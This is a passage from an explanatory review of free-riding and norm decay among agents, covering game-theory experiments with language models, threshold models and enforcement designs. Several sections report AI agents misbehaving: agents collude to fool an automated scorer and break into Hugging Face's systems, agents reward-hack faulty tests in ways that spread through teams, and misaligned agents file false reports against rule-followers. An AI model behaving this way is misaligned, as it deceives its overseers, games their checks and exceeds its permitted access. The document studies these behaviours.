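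In the Stag Hunt, the shaper's influence helped both sides. Two naive learners usually settled for hares, but a shaper and its opponent always ended up hunting the stag together. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper got its highest payoff from mutual cooperation. The shaper then led its opponent to cooperate, earning 5.88 to the opponent's 2.86. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both scores, it cooperated while the opponent defected. Piche and colleagues' cooperators were also vulnerable to defection.

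ShapeLLM has only been tested on one small model that answers with a single word, so it is unclear how much influence a shaper would have in real conversation. The opponent was also updating its weights on games with the shaper, and a model that doesn't train on its interactions can't be shaped this way.

### When shapers meet

However, a model can still adapt within a conversation, and that may be enough for another agent to extort it. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to identify its partner and adjust during a game, then trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first. When they trained two of these extorting agents against each other, the two pushed each other into cooperating more.

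The agents cooperated only when they had to work out whom they were facing, because adapting during the game left them open to extortion, which made cooperation possible. When Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing, they had no need to adapt, so the other side could not extort them and both defected.

Lee and colleagues found the same two-sided behavior with a method that learns its own rule for updating the agent, using only the agent's experience and payoffs. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent ended up cooperating in 16.4 per cent of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent using its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on the agent changing strategy along the way. Two copies of the agent, by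 contrast, cooperated with each other in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.

Mutual pressure can leave both agents worse off. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, M-FOS and a related shaper, both trained only against naive learners, kept driving straight. The new agent didn't yield either, so its games against them mostly ended in crashes.

These results all come from two-player games, where each player knows whom to reward or punish. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, which multiplies each other agent's advantage by the same record of how the learning agent has fared, then adds up the results. That record doesn't show who caused a bad result. If one member of the group is greedy and the learning agent does badly, the added term favours actions that hurt all the others, including those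 who showed restraint.

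## Free-riding by language models in groups that share a resource

Economists study free-riding in groups with the public goods game, and researchers have run it and several related games with language models.

### The public goods game

Four players have 10 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing.

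| | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 64 | 16 | – |
| Three contribute, one keeps everything | 48 | 12 | 22 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 | – | 10 |

A player gets back 0.4 of each token they put in the pot, so they lose 0.6 per token whatever the others do. Players who care only about their own tokens will therefore contribute nothing and end with 10 each, although they would each have had 16 if everyone had contributed everything.

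The lone free-rider ends with 22 and the other three with 12 each. If they had also kept their tokens, everyone would have 10 and the free-rider would have no lead, so by the removal test it is exploiting their restraint. But the scores don't show why it withheld. It may withhold regardless of what the others do, it may withhold because they contribute and it can benefit from that, or it may have given up after seeing others withhold. To find out, researchers have to change what the others do and see whether the model changes too. Most studies don't do this. The clearest exceptions had models write their strategies as code or placed them among scripted partners.

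### Reasoning models that kept their tokens

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave each model 20 tokens and used the same multiplier of 1.6. Before each round, every model chose between an institution without sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens from a separate pool to punish low contributors or reward high ones. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. In the example above, if each contributor spent one token on punishment, the free-rider would end with 13 tokens instead of 22, fewer than the 16 it would have had by contributing.

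Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, contributed about 18.7 tokens on average and joined the sanctioning institution up to 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), contributed about 5.4 tokens and joined the institution 28 per cent of the time. The most cooperative models mainly used rewards, whereas people tend to prefer punishment.

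One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens and concluded that it would gain most by free-riding. Without sanctions, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so the agent would have reached the same conclusion if they had contributed nothing. Its reasoning may sound like a decision to exploit them, but it isn't enough to show one. Avoiding the sanctioning institution isn't enough either, since anyone who intends to withhold tokens has a reason to avoid punishment. The other players were also adjusting their contributions from round to round, so the study's results can't be used to distinguish exploitation from other motives.

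Language models can cooperate poorly even when they have nothing to gain by withholding help. In an experiment where helping cost nothing and the instructions were to maximize the group's revenue, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

### Contracts, mediators and changing partners

Among newer models, reasoning no longer seems to make much difference to whether they cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. When the models played only once, all the recent ones defected almost every time. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode about 80 per cent of the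 time in the public goods game.

The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates. GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the others between 0.09 and 0.14. The researchers then simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn more. Eventually no one used GPT-4o, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The drop suggests that the other models' small gains over universal defection came largely from GPT-4o's restraint. It doesn't show that they defected because of that restraint, since all players moved simultaneously in a single round and couldn't see whether their partners would cooperate.

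Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players:

| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records that include their earlier partners' behavior | 23% |
| New partners each round, with only their own records | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
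| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

A contract commits players to transfer points depending on what they do. In this study's public goods game, a lone free-rider gets 2 points and the two contributors get 1 each, whereas full cooperation would give everyone 1.5. If a contract makes the free-rider give each contributor 0.5 points, it ends with 1 and they end with 1.5. The free-rider would then have done better by contributing, so contributing is no longer restraint in the strict sense.

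A mediator makes choices for the players who delegate to it. For example, it might contribute for all three players if they all delegate, and for none of them otherwise. A player who stays out and keeps its tokens then gets 1 point instead of 1.5. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They may simply have become less cooperative as play went on, since partners lacked a record only at the start. They weren't singling out cooperators to defect on, as some Q-learners did, because they also defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had just defected.

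When users in the simulated population could again switch to higher-earning models, the score rose to at least 0.99 with contracts, mediation or fixed partners. The same switching had pushed the score towards zero without any of these mechanisms.

### What models do with a longer record

The models in *CoopEval* were shown at most the last three rounds of play. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past rounds shown from 0 to 80. Copies of the same open model played one another for up to 500 rounds, and were told that after each round there was a 99 per cent chance of another. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they were shown more past rounds.

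These are the cooperation rates in the public goods game:

| Model | No record | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2% | 43.5% | 5.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8% | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6% | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

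None of these models scores low in every column, as a model would if it withheld regardless of what the others did. To find out what caused the decline in cooperation, Liu and colleagues turned to another game, the Trust game, where they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The models therefore seem to have defected because they had seen defection, since an exploiter would have taken a record of cooperation as a sign that it could safely defect.

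The evidence isn't conclusive. The invented rounds also showed the model cooperating, so it may have been continuing its own apparent habit rather than responding to its partner.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In one game with an 80-round record, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it had to reason first. But when the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, its cooperation in the public goods game with an 80-round record rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Since 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate unconditionally, which would make it easy for a free-rider to exploit.

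### Strategies written as code

We can see more directly how a strategy depends on other players if a model writes the whole strategy down in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies and then turn them into programs. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, with several synonyms for each. Each model produced 512 selfish and 512 collective programs for every game.

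The researchers ran each program against every possible sequence of contributions by three opponents over seven rounds, 5,461 histories in all. In the public goods game, the selfish programs contributed in only 8 to 14 per cent of these histories, depending on the model. They mostly withheld contributions regardless of what the others had done, so they would exploit a group of contributors without first having to recognise that its members were contributing.

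However, 4,096 of the histories lead up to the final round, when a player has no future cooperation to protect. The averages therefore mostly reflect how the programs end a game. Gemini's selfish programs contributed far more often in earlier rounds, and groups made up only of them still did well. Groups of GPT's selfish programs earned close to the minimum, and their members showed hardly any restraint for others to exploit.

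The collective programs contributed in 39 to 68 per cent of histories, and their restraint depended largely on what their opponents had done. On average, the programs from Claude and GPT came closest to contributing whenever at least one of their three opponents had contributed in the previous round. Gemini's were closer to contributing only if all three had.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In the public goods game, the population ended up with 65 per cent of the possible welfare in groups of 4, but only 4 per cent in groups of 64. In a game where players harvest a shared resource that regrows, the figures were 91 and 15 per cent.

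Some of the difference in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. The game doubles the pot regardless of group size, so a contributed unit returns 2/4, or 0.5, to the contributor in a group of 4, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. The private gain from withholding a unit therefore nearly doubles, from 0.5 to about 0.97. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of contributors by chance, and their high earnings then encourage others to copy them.

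### Scripted partners and a shared disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models free-ride on others' contributions. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left; otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

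The researchers placed one model among five scripted partners who always gave the same amount. If the partners always gave 0, the model couldn't reach the target alone. If they always gave 4, they would reach it without help. In both cases the model would do best to give nothing, although it had to discover this from its partners' moves. These are the average totals it gave:

| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
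|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

GPT-5.6 Luna behaved most like a free-rider. Among copies of itself, it gave about 20 units whenever there was any risk. Among generous partners, it gave only 4.5 units and kept 35.5, while they were left with nothing. When its partners gave nothing, it had 31.5 units before any disaster and they had 40, so its lead over the generous partners depended entirely on their contributions.

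Claude gave more to generous partners than to stingy ones, which looks more like conditional cooperation. Qwen and Grok often kept contributing after this could no longer change the outcome, which benefited nobody. Huynh and colleagues didn't show the models a running total, so some of these late contributions may be due to poor arithmetic.

The pattern was similar when the models played one another. Grok usually gave more than an equal share, and most of the other models gave less as the number of Grok players in the group increased. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units. Luna held back from the start, whereas Claude and Gemini gave less than an equal share because they stopped contributing once the pool reached its target.

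Qwen typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but groups with five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If Qwen's missing contribution leaves the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target, Qwen has 22 units left and each of the others has 20. With a 90 per cent chance of disaster, they can expect to keep 2.2 and 2 units respectively. If Qwen had given 2 units in the last round, everyone would have kept 20.

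Qwen finishes slightly ahead of the others but far worse off than if it had contributed. When grouped with copies of itself, it skipped the last payment equally often whether the group still needed it or the others had already covered the target. It seems to have based its choice on the round number rather than taking advantage of the others' payments.

Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, though this only cost them money and protected nobody. The prompt may explain why they looked so much more generous than the models in *CoopEval*, because it said the group "must" reach the target and gave no goal for the individual player. Neutral wording changed little. But when the researchers added a sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, so their earlier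 generosity was apparently a default.

### Agents that risked their own task for the group

Some agents outside these games have taken risks for others without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Many had tasks that had accidentally been made impossible, and they used the board to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about the scorer.

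METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how the agents behaved. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine about 1,300 transcripts.

Knowledge about the scorer was a public good for these agents, since everyone on the board could use the result of an experiment while the agent that ran it bore the risk. Some agents volunteered to crash their own target program to see whether an easier version would load in its place, though they would almost certainly fail if it didn't. Others left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. In METR's paraphrase, one reasoned that it wouldn't see the result itself but that leaving the script would be altruistic.

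A free-rider would have left these experiments to others, but some of the volunteers had little to lose. Many agents had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them. One agent received a message that it would suffer "NO scoring value loss" and that its experiment "saves hundreds". Volunteering in that position is like contributing tokens in the public goods game after they have become worthless to their owner.

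The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts backed out of running its own. It estimated that the script was more than 10 per cent likely to ruin its task, and deleted the script minutes before submitting, after others had already taken that risk. This looks like free-riding, although it isn't clear how much the others' results had helped it.

The agents' willingness to help one another also didn't extend to outsiders. They were working together to cheat on OpenAI's test, and they broke into another company's systems to find a way to do it.

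The LessWrong post *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that selfish agents could have agreed to such sacrifices in advance. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one agent can double this for the other 99 by giving up its own chance. If they draw lots to choose who makes the sacrifice, each agent has a 19.8 per cent chance of passing before the draw (0.99 × 20). But the agent that loses the draw would do better to back out, and commenters pointed out that nothing bound it to the plan. The post's author later conceded that many common reinforcement learning methods wouldn't teach agents to keep such a commitment, and described the sacrifices as "a bit mysterious".

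Another post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, suggests that OpenAI may have trained the model in groups and rewarded it for the group's result. Sacrificing its own score could then be a habit that training had rewarded. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin offers the same explanation and two others. The agents may have picked up solidarity from human writing, or been trained to be so agreeable that they gave in when others kept asking. The recruiters' messages fit the last explanation, but Rubin stresses that all three are hypotheses.

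## How a norm decays when some parties profit from others keeping it

In most of the cases so far, the exploited parties kept holding back. But restraint is often conditional, and parties who see others profit from violating a norm may stop following it themselves. How far the norm erodes depends mostly on how everyone else reacts to the exploiter.

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes how such a collapse can spread. A person's threshold is the number of others who must take an action before that person takes it too. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the model also applies to breaking a norm. A party with a threshold of 0 breaks the norm whatever the others do, while a party with a threshold of 30 keeps it until 30 others have broken it.

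Suppose 100 fishing crews have agreed on a closed season, and each has a threshold, which is the number of other crews it must see fishing before it goes out too. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The crew with a threshold of 0 goes out, the crew with a threshold of 1 follows, then the crew with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are fishing. If the crew with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first crew would still go out, but no other crew would follow, and 99 crews would stay in harbour.

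Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that two such groups have nearly the same average threshold (here 49.5 and 49.51). They also give the general condition for complete collapse: at every level L from 0 to 99, more than L parties must have a threshold of L or less. The second group fails this condition at L = 1, because only one crew has a threshold of 1 or less.

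Real people don't have such exact thresholds, so Macy and Evtushenko replaced the sharp cut-off with a probability of joining in:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

T is the party's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that has already acted, and m sets how strictly people stick to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, one of the paper's values, a crew with a threshold of 2 that sees one violation has a 45 per cent chance of going out anyway, so the gap that stopped the collapse wouldn't stop it for long. A crew with a threshold of 50 that sees one violation would go out only about once in 18,000 turns.

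This small amount of randomness largely removed the unpredictability of Granovetter's model, but it could also start a chain reaction in a group where nobody would otherwise have moved first. A norm is therefore safer if everyone else is much less willing to break it than the few parties who do so unprompted, not just slightly less willing.

### Why the exploiter's gain doesn't measure the harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fishing in the closed season earns a crew 2 and costs each of the other 99 crews 0.1, because it leaves fewer fish.

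| | Violations stop at one crew | Violations spread to all |
|---|---|---|
| First crew's gain when it goes out | 2 | 2 |
| First crew's final result | 2 | −7.9 |
| Combined loss of the other 99 crews | 9.9 | 782.1 |

The first crew does the same thing for the same immediate gain in both groups, but the others lose 79 times as much in the second group. The first crew's final result is an even worse measure of the harm than its immediate gain, because the crew that set off the larger losses ends up losing too.

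We can't blame the whole loss on the first crew, though. If the crew with a threshold of 40 had stayed in harbour regardless, the violations would have stopped at 40. Every crew except the last was necessary for the violations that came after its own, so adding up the losses each crew made possible would count the same losses many times.

The harm also depends on who sees the violation. A crew that fishes secretly at night earns as much as one that fishes openly at noon, but it sets no example unless somebody finds out. As with false white flags, much of the harm may fall on people who had nothing to do with the original violation.

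### Decline without a dedicated exploiter

Conditional restraint can also decay gradually. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) studied why contributions to a public good usually fall over time. They had 140 students in Zurich play the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each. Each student stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. About 55 per cent gave more when the others gave more, and 23 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 per cent gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The rest fitted no clear pattern.

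The students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. The 23 per cent who never gave anything seem the obvious culprits, but simulations showed that they weren't necessary. When Fischbacher and Gächter replaced everybody with identical average players, contributions declined about as much. The average player contributed

0.956 + 0.425 × the average contribution of the others.

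Such a player follows the others' example but gives less than they do whenever the others give more than about 1.7 tokens. If players had fully matched what they expected the others to give, contributions would have stayed at about 8 tokens.

The formula also lets us estimate how much difference one determined free-rider would make. Suppose each average player starts at 8 tokens and expects the others to repeat their last contributions:

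| Round | Each of four average players gives | Each of three gives if the fourth player always gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Eventually | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The free-rider speeds up the decline but causes only a small part of it. The real decline was slower than in the table because people only partly adjusted their expectations after each round.

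Giving a little less than the others is a mild form of exploitation, because the person who does it comes out slightly ahead only if the others give more. In this game, most people did it some of the time, and hardly any of them needed to be selfish for the group to end up close to universal free-riding.

### Bad examples count for more than good ones

People in a public goods game may cut their contributions to avoid being exploited. *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) removed this motive. Over 20 rounds, 842 students each decided whether to give money to a charity, take money from it, or leave both sides with equal amounts. A student's decision affected only that student and their own charity, so nobody could exploit or punish another participant. Separate experiments confirmed that people recognized a norm against taking.

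Students who couldn't see one another's decisions gave steadily. Donations were about 20 per cent lower among those who could. These students gave much less after seeing others take from a charity, but didn't give more after seeing others give. Seeing other people violate the norm therefore weakened it, even when the violations didn't harm the observer.

In a third version, students also learned whether the others in their group had answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team correctly. Donations then stayed close to those of students who saw nothing, because good examples now had an effect too. Bicchieri and colleagues think that the shared knowledge, or shared ignorance, made the students feel like a group. They acknowledge that they would need another control group to rule out the possibility that simply showing more information had an effect.

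Closeness had a less desirable effect in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* by Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues (2026). In the week before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 750 Democrats and Republicans to click on the brightest square in a row of 100. Squares further to the right paid more, so people could earn more by breaking the rule slightly or completely. The average first choice was 0.34 on a scale from 0 (obeying the rule) to 1 (choosing the most profitable square).

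Each participant then saw an earlier participant's choice and chose again. Seeing someone follow the rule lowered the average by 0.013, while seeing a major violation raised it by 0.148. Major violations had more influence when they came from a supporter of the participant's own party. Closeness can therefore increase the influence of a bad example as well as a good one. We can't tell from these two experiments when to expect each effect, because they differ in too many ways. One used repeated donations and a baseball question, and the other used single examples and party loyalty.

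After seeing a minor violation, many participants copied it and a minority went further. Molleman and colleagues simulated the consequences in a group of 100 agents who mostly followed a rule at first. When agents only imitated one another, the group could never become worse than its worst member had been at the start. But when agents occasionally went beyond the violations they saw, the whole group ended up breaking the rule completely. A program that keeps testing whether a slightly larger violation brings a slightly larger gain could have the same effect on a group of people who would never have escalated by themselves.

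### When retaliation stops being a threat

A norm can also collapse before anyone sets a bad example, because one side loses its ability to retaliate. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) models two political parties that could each tilt elections by legal means, such as gerrymandering (drawing district boundaries to favour one party). No constitution can rule out every such move, so fair elections depend partly on both parties choosing not to make them, which political scientists call forbearance. In the model, a party forbears because it expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't.

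The law matters because it limits how much damage each party can do once forbearance ends. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose party A can gain 6 seats from party B by redrawing districts. Once either party starts, each also bears a cost equivalent to 2 seats at every election, from lawsuits and lost public trust. B retaliates from the second election onwards, and each election counts for 0.9 times the one before:

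| Seats B can win back | A's result at the first election | A's result at each later election | Total value to A of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 22 |

A gains nothing by starting if B can hit back equally hard, but gains a lot if B can't. The turning point is at about 4.4 seats. A has the same ambitions in both rows, and B hasn't provoked A in either.

Helmke and colleagues argue that this kind of imbalance has eroded forbearance in the United States since the civil rights era. On their account, it arises when legal tactics harm some social groups more than others and those groups mostly support the same party. Gerrymandering weakens the influence of urban voters. Voter ID requirements and bans on voting by former felons disproportionately exclude minorities and poorer people. As these groups have increasingly moved to the Democratic Party, Republicans have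 gained more opportunity to tilt the rules and have less to fear from retaliation.

Helmke and colleagues don't try to rule out other explanations. The University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* reports their view that Democrats are largely powerless to retaliate against gerrymandering. That view reflects conditions in 2021, and each party's options can change with court rulings and control of state governments.

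In a follow-up essay, *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, Helmke and Paine (2022) add that forbearance needs both parties to cooperate, so either one can end it. Sanctions in Diplomacy had a similar weakness, because they stopped deterring betrayal once the victims were too weak to retaliate.

If A tilts the rules in its favor while B holds back, A is exploiting B's restraint. But if B retaliates as far as the law allows and A is still ahead, A's remaining lead comes from the uneven rules. In the second row, A takes 6 seats while B holds back and keeps 4 after B retaliates fully, so only 2 of the 6 depended on B's restraint.

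### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on how violations spread among language models. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code tailored to them. If an agent couldn't complete the task honestly, it was supposed to stop and explain why. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

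Other agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even before there was any earlier work to see, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

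A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, most of these agents behaved as if they had a threshold of 0 or 1, so very little would tip a group of them into cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This kind of contagion is therefore not inevitable for language models, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

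Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the faulty test.

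Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This is less reliable than the comparison between labels, because Vaid didn't control who had a cheating neighbour once cheating began to spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

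None of these agents was exploiting restraint. A cheater's code would have passed just as well if all its teammates had cheated too, and its success didn't harm them. The experiments therefore leave out retaliation and resentment, which matter a great deal when one party profits at another's expense. The cheating also spread partly because agents learned a technique from one another. That would matter less for simple violations, such as keeping tokens or catching more fish, which agents don't need to be taught.

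Agents copied the same code much more often when the system had labeled it as accepted, and in their written reasoning they often cited the acceptance as the reason. They apparently took a tolerated violation as permission. This effect probably carries over to cases where agents exploit others' restraint. If agents can see others do this and get away with it, they may conclude that it is permitted.

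Honest agents could stop much of the cheating by warning teammates early. In teams without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. That number fell to 12 when a teammate had posted a warning and to 2 when there were two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Agents that learn what to punish

Sanctions can make violations unprofitable, but agents first have to learn which behavior to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn this from one another. An agent can zap any other agent within range with a beam, which counts as disapproval. Passing up a chance to zap counts as approval. All agents see all these events, and each uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behavior. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves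 of.

This creates a bandwagon effect. If a few agents happen to punish free-riding early in training, the others learn to expect disapproval for it and start punishing it too. In two games that required collective action, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more. The same process can also spread a less useful norm, because the agents learn what their group punishes, whether or not that is good for the group.

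Treating silence as approval creates another risk. If agents leave an exploiter unpunished because punishing it is inconvenient, everyone's classifier learns to give exploitation something like the accepted label in Vaid's teams, even though nobody meant to approve of it.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) found that a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce a useful one. The agents gathered berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison took effect only later, so agents had difficulty learning what had made them ill. A taboo helped because other agents immediately punished anyone who ate the poisonous berries.

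The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and comply with the taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of training. The extra taboo probably helped by giving them more practice. Norms that protect restraint may also depend on such practice if serious violations are rare. But a benefit in the middle of training doesn't show that a group with well-established norms should keep pointless rules.

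### Enforcement that withstands misuse

Agents can misuse the power to punish. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated marketing agents on social media, competing chatbots and fishing crews sharing a lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused agent. Half of the agents were misaligned, some because they were instructed to win at all costs and others because they had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code.

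The misaligned agents broke the rules more often and also used the reporting system against competitors who followed the rules. The agents trained on harmful material did this without any instruction or relevant training. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as these violators. This behavior also exploits restraint, because the misaligned agents' advantage depended on the others reporting honestly.

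In the fishery, however, the agents trained on harmful material mostly filed accurate reports. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so they had a selfish reason to report the real offenders. Peer enforcement may therefore work better where a violation directly harms the agents who can report it.

Ye and Steinhardt then looked for designs that would hold up elsewhere. The first improvement was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. The next was to keep track of how reliable each agent's reports had been, using the score

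(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of reports the checker confirmed and f is the number it rejected. Every agent starts at 2/3. Reports from agents with low scores carry less weight, and may not trigger a check unless other agents report the same target.

An agent could still keep a reasonable score by mixing true and false reports. The final design therefore makes each rejected report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second counts as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

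| Reports confirmed | Reports rejected | Simple score | Score with escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

An honest agent that makes one mistake keeps most of its influence, while a habitual false reporter soon has almost none.

Ye and Steinhardt tested the designs in 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. They measured how well each design removed violators while sparing everybody else, with 1 meaning no better than removing agents at random:

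| Design | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check reports and remove anyone whose report fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Track reliability | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Track reliability with escalating penalties | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing anyone whose report failed the check worked very well against agents explicitly told to misuse the system. But it also removed honest agents for occasional mistakes, and it had the worst result of any design. Escalating penalties never reached the highest scores, but they ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. They are the safer choice for anyone who doesn't know what kind of agents will take part.

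In these simulations, half the agents were good and half were bad, so a real population might behave differently. The designs also depend on a language model to judge the reports, and a more capable agent might learn to fool it. Because agents report only violations of stated rules, these designs don't address sheltering.

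## Whether training should penalize exploiting cooperative conventions

Other agents can sanction a norm violation only after it happens. A developer can act earlier, during training, by lowering an agent's reward whenever it exploits a partner's restraint. When researchers tried this in simple games, the penalty stopped the exploitation but had an odd side effect.

### Agents that pay for betrayal

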